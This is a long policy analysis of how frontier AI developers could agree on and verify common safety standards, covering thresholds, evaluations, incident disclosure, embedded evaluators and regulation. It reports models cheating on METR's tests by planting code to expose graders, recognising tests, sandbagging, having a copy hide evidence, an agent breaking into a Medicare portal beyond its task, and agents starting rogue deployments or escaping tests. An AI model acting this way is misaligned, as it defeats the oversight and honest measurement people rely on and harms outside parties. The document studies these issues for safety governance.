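Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cover cyberattacks in their frameworks, but they set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its threshold at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR compared in December 2025, based its thresholds on when the company would need stronger protections and specified the safeguards required at each one.

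AI developers define dangerous cyber capabilities differently, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations, but an expert has to direct every step. It would not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, because it needs human help, and it might not reach the lower "High" level, which is mainly about automating attacks. Google DeepMind could still decide that the model had crossed its threshold if an expert could use it to cause a disaster. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sets its threshold much lower, at models that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". Read literally, that would include almost any model that writes good code.

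The differences are easiest to see for biological weapons, because METR quotes several companies' thresholds side by side.

| Company and threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025 policy, since replaced) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
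| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Microsoft, High | Someone with medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat |

A model that could help a biology student grow a known pathogen, but not spread it, would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold. It could fall below Anthropic's and Microsoft's, which also require help with using the weapon. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on an estimate of how much harm the student might do. OpenAI's tests cover the release of a pathogen as well as its production, so its staff might apply the threshold more narrowly than the wording suggests. But the companies lack a common standard if the result depends on how each company's staff interpret its threshold.

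OpenAI even has two definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody but did $5 billion of damage would therefore count as severe under the second definition but not the first. OpenAI says the two documents have different purposes, since one follows the law and the other describes the company's own approach.

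### When one test gives three answers

Even if companies agreed on the wording of a threshold, they would still need a reliable test for it. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that would reveal the tests METR was going to use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

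Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the testers exclude the four attempts that involved cheating. A rule that applied to any model with a success rate of at least 50% on such tasks would therefore apply to this one unless the testers counted cheating as failure.

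METR's real results varied far more.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's normal method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares measuring the model to weighing someone on a scale that shows 130 pounds when they are barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when they put on boots.

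None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Throwing out the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. There is a case for counting cheating as success, though it sounds absurd, because a criminal using the model would not care whether it followed the rules, and breaking into a test is a sign of hacking skill. METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different results from the same model and the same tasks.

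METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relied on expert judgment rather than a measurement that someone else could repeat.

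### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that so much of this misbehaviour was easy to see. If OpenAI was catching open cheating, it would probably also catch something worse. But if a later model shows less misbehaviour, that could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

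Astra's test results are hard to interpret. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards removed, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes this to better training, and Astra did solve some of the tasks honestly. But the score alone doesn't show whether Astra has learned not to attack or has learned to recognise decoys. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the problem to get worse and wants developers to agree on norms for testing.

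A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome this, or else to assume the model has the highest ability that is plausible. Assuming the highest is sensible when the range of plausible abilities is narrow, but testers who did so with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to choose between 40 hours and 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

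### How far common standards have come

Safety practices have converged somewhat through informal borrowing, though companies have adopted each other's vocabulary and procedures much more readily than each other's thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* acknowledges in its footnotes that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track draw partly on Meta's framework, and that its pre-release model reports resemble Anthropic's. It also draws on advice from the Frontier Model Forum.

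The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But each company still writes its own levels. OpenAI's top level for cyberattacks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met, so Astra has no level left to reach unless OpenAI adds a higher one.

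The signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet to discuss standards, but the deadlines that followed cover each company's own controls, not a common test. Two months after the signing, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If one of the signatories could not tell, the Accord had not yet produced a working common standard.

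### A proposal to measure every model by its predictions

Pachocki made the most specific proposal for a common measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which suggested comparing models by their perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text it has not seen, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for its recent models.

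If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 45% or more. These small gains came with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, while the recent models can do advanced mathematics and carry out cyberattacks. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

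Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. This limit would restrain a model even if nobody had thought to test for the particular danger it posed. A prediction test also offers fewer chances to cheat than METR's tasks, because there is no hidden answer that the model could gain access to.

But perplexity provides only the first of the four parts of a standard. Developers use different data for training and testing, so they cannot yet compare their numbers. They would also have to agree on the limit and on how much their monitoring must improve before anyone could exceed it. InfoCom, a Greek technology site that draws on TechCrunch, points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures and that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

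According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists a more basic weakness, which is that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous at a later stage of training. For this reason OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which brings back the problem of models cheating on tests or recognizing them.

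Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the proposed measure a good candidate to be one of several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but prefers it to measuring only computing power, because developers have been learning to get more from the same amount of computing.

### Whether to set standards before the tests are good

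An early standard could lock in a bad measure. Companies would train their models to do well on the official test, auditors would learn to run it, and governments might write it into law. Tests can also go out of date quickly. Once Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could not distinguish it from a more capable model, and OpenAI was not sure the score was genuine.

Companies could still agree on a standard that allows tests to be replaced. It would describe the danger, name the best current test for it, and set a date on which that test expires. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it replaced a compromised test with one based on newer flaws and kept the same threshold. Waiting for a perfect test would not protect anyone from bad measures, because companies already use imperfect tests, which differ from one company to another, to decide whether to release their models.

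The greater risk is that companies revise their own rules. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it gave AI self-improvement its own category, but it stopped covering persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of dangers that need more research. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies, and that it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Still, a company that revises its own rules can remove one it is about to break. A joint body would be less open to suspicion of this, provided that no member could change the rules alone.

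Developers also need a rule for inconclusive tests. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a risk threshold when it could not rule that out, and other developers could do the same before they agree on a single test. This would sometimes delay safe models, but the delays would give every developer a reason to fund better tests.

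## Whether rivals can observe each other's safety practices

A safety standard restrains a company only if somebody else can find out whether the company has met it. If a developer can skip a promised test without its rivals noticing, the prospect of their response does little to deter it. Observation can also keep a developer from cutting its safety work in response to a false rumour that a rival has done so.

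### How slow detection weakens an agreement

The basic repeated game, in which six firms need a discount factor, δ, of at least 0.83 to keep cooperating, assumes that everybody sees a defection by the end of the period. Suppose instead that cheating goes unseen for k periods. The defector then takes the whole prize, π, in each of those periods before cooperation ends, and receives

π + δπ + … + δᵏ⁻¹π = π(1 − δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ).

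A firm that keeps cooperating receives (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ), as before. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 1/n ≥ 1 − δᵏ, which gives

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/k).

For six firms, the threshold rises from 0.83 when detection takes one period to 0.91 when it takes two, and to 0.96 when it takes four.

Firms that discount the future only at the rate of interest could still tolerate long delays in detecting cheating. At 10% a year, six firms could keep cooperating even if cheating stayed hidden for almost two years. Delay matters much more if the race might end before anyone notices the cheating. The table shows the longest delay firms can tolerate if they value future profits as much as present ones but think the race may end in any given month.

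| Chance per month of the race ending | Two firms | Six firms | Twelve firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months | 9 months | 4.3 months |
| 5% | 14 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 months |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |

These figures are only illustrative because they rest on the basic game's other simplifications. For example, if cheating improves a firm's chance of winning the race, its rivals need to catch it sooner.

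### What outsiders can see

Rivals can buy access to a developer's released models and test them. They can also read its system cards, the reports it publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. They know much less about what happens before release.

| Part of the work | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released models | Models that only the company's staff use |
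| Safety tests | Results in system cards | Tests the company did not publish |
| Training | Pauses and restarts that the company announces | What the training rewards and how the model behaves during it |
| Internal deployment | General descriptions in published risk reports | What the models do each day and what the monitoring catches |
| Incidents | Those that the company or the victim discloses | Those that nobody has noticed or disclosed |
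| Safety staff | Public statements and departures | How many there are and whether managers take their advice |

Developers that rely on rivals' announcements can learn of a restart too late. OpenAI resumed training in October and said nothing about it for three weeks. A rival that had also paused and was waiting for an announcement would have lost those three weeks.

Outsiders can learn much more when a company gives them access to internal information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it received the unredacted text and a draft of the company's internal review, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

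### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out for almost three months. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

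The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
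| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (KBIA, 2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but the released documents put it in June. The article also reports that the government's inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had missed the break-in.

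OpenAI itself seems to have been unaware of the break-in for up to 54 days. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it found the break-in only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it began reviewing its models' past activity. The review covered billions of runs. A company can promise to report every incident promptly and still say nothing for months because it has not noticed one. Incidents may become harder to notice, since METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

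ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and that it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a short warning first. It also emailed the notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public.

That resembles the procedure in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Under the policy, OpenAI first reports a flaw privately, generally through the software owner's normal channel, and usually makes it public only with the owner's consent. Keeping an unfixed flaw private makes sense because publicity could help attackers, but it makes less sense when OpenAI's own agent has exploited the flaw, since other developers and possible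 victims also need to know how the agent behaved.

Rivals cannot rely on victims to tell them about a developer's failures, because victims may have their own reasons to keep quiet. After the break-in at Services Australia, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the incident without mutual consent.

OpenAI has since introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents. Press reports quoted in the Australian emails said the company would publish an incident within six business days once it was ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needed a minor investigation. Those deadlines could shorten the second delay but not the first.

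The break-in took 97 days, just over three months, to become public. Six firms could just tolerate a delay that long if they saw a 5% chance of the race ending each month, but not if they saw a 10% chance. A quietly dropped safety test would be harder to detect than a break-in, which leaves traces on somebody else's server, because dropping a test harms nobody straight away and leaves no evidence outside the company.

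### Which secrets developers need to keep

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep their records from rivals, because the same records can contain both evidence of danger and valuable technical knowledge. For example, an assessor checking whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people has to look at the training tasks and how the company scored them. A rival could use those records to train a better model.

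Other information would be much less useful to a competitor:

- Companies could safely publish whether they ran each promised test, how many people work on safety, and what happened in an incident.
- They could share new tricks for getting round safeguards privately with other developers, because criminals could use them too.
- They have a stronger case for withholding training data, the details of how they reward models, the design of the model itself and plans for unreleased products.

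Safety techniques are harder to classify. A method that stops a model from cheating also makes it a better product, so its inventor may want to keep it secret. But the public would be safer if every developer copied it.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies also worry that outside evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. The second would make it harder for anyone to compare companies.

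Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees a test in advance can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem" and explores cryptographic and hardware-based solutions. These are most relevant to testing a model, where an evaluator might in principle run a secret test on a secret model and reveal only the score. They would be less useful for interviewing staff or searching training records for a problem that nobody has thought of.

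### What rivals have shown each other

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to warn one another about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This arrangement can work well for a newly discovered trick that threatens everyone, because a company loses little by sharing it. It is poorly suited to detecting cheating, because members see only what others choose to tell them. Thomas points out that the Forum also has no legal authority and no government oversight.

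In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company used its own in-house tests, with some external safeguards turned off. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped people do harm or could undermine safety tests. The companies published their findings in parallel that August.

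A rival's tests can catch problems that the developer's own tests miss, and a rival has little reason to hide what it finds. But each company could already buy access to the other's public models, so the exercise mainly let them test those models with fewer safeguards. It did not show either company how the other trained its models or used them internally.

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a stronger arrangement. In October 2023 OpenAI described a joint board that had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain level of capability, starting with GPT-4. The board did not cover training. The two companies were also close commercial partners, so the board is weak evidence that ordinary rivals would give each other a veto.

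### What outside investigators have seen

Outside evaluators had very little access until recently. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post, found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) still found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They add that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

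The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why time matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access to records would not have solved this problem without more people to read them.

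The closest thing to mutual observation so far is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw step-by-step reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

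They did have other protections. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Participants could also remove private information, and METR flagged a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report therefore gives a useful picture of the industry but does not help a developer identify careless rivals.

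### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. By early December each had reached agreements, but the terms differed greatly.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it is examining | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
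| Anthropic | METR | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
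| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

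Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with staff and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its work as a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

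Critics objected that evaluators did not get the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

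*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for an agreement between rivals. The assessments may reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models, but a rival deciding whether to keep its side of the agreement also needs to know whether OpenAI has kept its own.

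Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a well-designed rule about information from employees. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers can at least see where OpenAI has withheld an answer.

It is too early to judge the results, because Transluce's six weeks would not have ended by early December and Apollo's four months had barely begun. But some related work is finished. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's system in the same way in March.

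### Employees who speak up

Employees can notice things that an evaluator never asks about. At Peach Bottom, engineers working inside the plant prompted the regulator to act after two years of INPO's inspections and warnings had failed.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the evaluators who arrived in November will learn less from them.

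California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. That gives the government a possible source of information, but the law does not give employees a general right to share confidential material with an evaluator, let alone a rival.

### Peers or neutral inspectors

Engineers on loan from a rival AI developer would know the work firsthand, as do the inspectors INPO borrows from other utilities. But they would also see methods worth copying, and they might exaggerate a competitor's faults or agree to overlook them in return for the same favour.

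Neutral inspectors avoid much of this conflict, but they depend on the companies for access. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though *Featured Research* says that companies have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected how it designed its pilot and how hard it pushed back on removals.

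Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that a group of evaluators opposed such business ties in an open letter. Goodfire reportedly rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests it is independent, although much of its work inside OpenAI resembles ordinary consulting.

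Neutral inspectors also need enough staff and good security. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, less than INPO's annual budget in 2010. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The two approaches can work together. Thomas suggests that developers lend safety staff to committees that write audit rules. Neutral inspectors could then apply them, so the people with the most expertise would help choose the audit questions without seeing their rivals' secrets.

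The inspectors would also have to share the results with every member. INPO's president reads each site's grade to all the chief executives. By contrast, METR avoided comparisons, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators work under separate terms. Developers could start with a short list of yes-or-no answers for each company, such as whether it ran the promised tests, kept models in training off the live internet and reported its incidents on time. None of those answers would help a rival train a better model.

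## The threat of government regulation

If a developer skips a promised safety test, its rivals can complain or skip their own tests, but a legislature can pass a law that binds all of them. That prospect gives companies a reason to adopt voluntary rules before the government imposes stricter ones. Economists call this pre-emption. American lawyers use the same word when a federal law overrides state laws, a separate issue that also affects AI developers.

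### When a threat is strong enough

Suppose six firms face an 80% chance of a law that would cost each of them 100. Following voluntary rules costs a firm 20, and each firm that follows them lowers the chance of the law by 10 percentage points.

| Firms following the rules | Chance of the law | Expected cost to a firm that follows them | Expected cost to a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | 80 |
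| One | 70% | 90 | 70 |
| Five | 30% | 50 | 30 |
| Six | 20% | 40 | – |

If all six firms follow the rules, the expected cost to each falls from 80 to 40. But each firm's own effort costs it 20 and brings it a benefit of only 10, so each would prefer to leave the work to the other five. A firm that drops out while the rest continue cuts its own cost from 40 to 30. The threat of regulation gives the industry a reason to act together, but it doesn't solve the free-rider problem.

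Legislators can change this by promising to hold off only if all six firms comply. A single defection then brings back the full 80% chance of a law. A firm would save 20 by defecting but lose 60, so it stays in. But one firm that doesn't mind the law can spoil the arrangement for the other five.

The threat of a law must also be worth avoiding, and the firms must be able to avoid it. If the law had only a 15% chance of passing, holding back to remove that chance would save each firm 15 but cost it 20. If the law will pass whatever the firms do, they gain nothing by holding back.

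### Why campaigners sometimes stand down

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, includes the people who want a law in its model. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay to organise a campaign for a law. If it does, the two sides lobby over how strict the law should be.

For example, a law might be worth 15 to the residents near a factory, and a campaign for it might cost them 10, leaving them a gain of 5. If the firms first make improvements worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the residents don't campaign. They gain 6 instead of 5, and the firms avoid a stricter rule. Maxwell and colleagues show that both sides can gain under certain conditions, because neither has to spend money to influence policy.

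The outcome depends on how hard it is to organise a campaign. If organising one cost only 1, the firms would have to offer improvements worth at least 14 to prevent it, and they might as well accept the law. If it cost 20, nobody would campaign and the firms could safely do nothing.

To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of toxic chemicals in American states from 1988 to 1992. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, since people who have already organised can campaign more easily. Releases fell faster in states with more members.

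This supports the theory but doesn't prove it. States with many conservationists may have had stricter officials, or customers and neighbours who complained directly to companies, and either could have reduced pollution even if companies didn't fear a new law. The government had also only recently begun publishing the figures, so companies everywhere faced unfamiliar publicity.

The model assumes that firms make improvements before the public decides whether to campaign for a law, and that they cannot reverse them. This assumption fits AI less well, because developers can rewrite their safety frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Campaigners who stopped seeking a law because of that pledge would have lost what they accepted instead, so they would need to stay organised enough to threaten a law again.

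### Inspections and explicit threats

Many firms promise to police themselves and then change little. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when such promises lead to improvement, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had a policy of reducing penalties for facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel treated taking part in this policy as a commitment to self-regulation, then looked at whether compliance improved.

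Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

The finding about explicit threats concerns a different kind of pressure from the one Maxwell and colleagues studied, so the two results need not conflict. A plant that expects regular inspections has a lasting reason to run its programme well, while one that signs up because an official has just threatened it may do only enough to satisfy that official. Short and Toffel think threats can also weaken managers' own sense that they ought to comply.

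Part of the result may simply reflect which plants regulators choose to threaten. They probably choose plants that they already suspect, and those plants might have followed through less often even without a threat.

Either way, the study gives little reason to expect that voluntary rules will reform the worst firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' goodwill where it exists but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

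One of the two favourable conditions held when AI developers signed the White House Accord, because the administration was not explicitly threatening them with a new law. But no American regulator routinely inspects how they develop their models, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that this makes them less likely to follow through.

### The laws that already apply

Several governments have already adopted regulations. The table separates the law that applied to frontier developers in early December 2026 from regulation that might still follow.

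| Jurisdiction | In force | Not yet in force, or only possible |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, with powers to inspect, restrict and fine | Formal investigations and the first fines |
| California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers | A federal law that overrides it |
| New York | None of the main duties of its frontier AI law | Those duties, from 1 January 2027 |
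| US federal government | General consumer-protection law | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House |
| Utah | No frontier AI law | A bill due to return in the next session |

The European Union has the strongest powers. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers whose models might cause widespread harm must red-team them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. Models already on the market when the duties began have a grace period.

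Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €40 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is €1.2 billion, which is large enough to matter even to a developer that would lose hundreds of millions in sales by delaying a model.

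The law also covers companies that stayed out of the American pledges. Developers of high-risk models must meet its duties even if they release those models under an open licence. In late August, the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, including Chinese developers. The EU can therefore press some companies that an agreement among leading American developers would miss, at least if those companies want European customers.

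The Commission is having difficulty finding out what incidents have occurred. In November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

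Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute how far the law reaches. Some think it covers only models already on the market, but most of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

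If the official is right, a developer could run a dangerous test with weak containment and come under the law only after something had gone wrong. A court may eventually have to decide whether the official is right. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and formal investigations as a further possibility, although Punto Informatico calls the Commission's action an investigation.

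California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets rules on safety frameworks and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a weak deterrent for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours.

California's law also complicates the theory of pre-emption. Developers' voluntary safety frameworks did not prevent a law, and instead gave legislators a model for one. The law is probably milder as a result, because it requires developers to do something that most of them were already doing.

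### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The American federal government has no comparable law on frontier AI, but it can enforce older ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, the day after the companies signed the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry was not a response to the Accord, although the timing makes it look like a warning. According to a person familiar with the inquiry, cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July.

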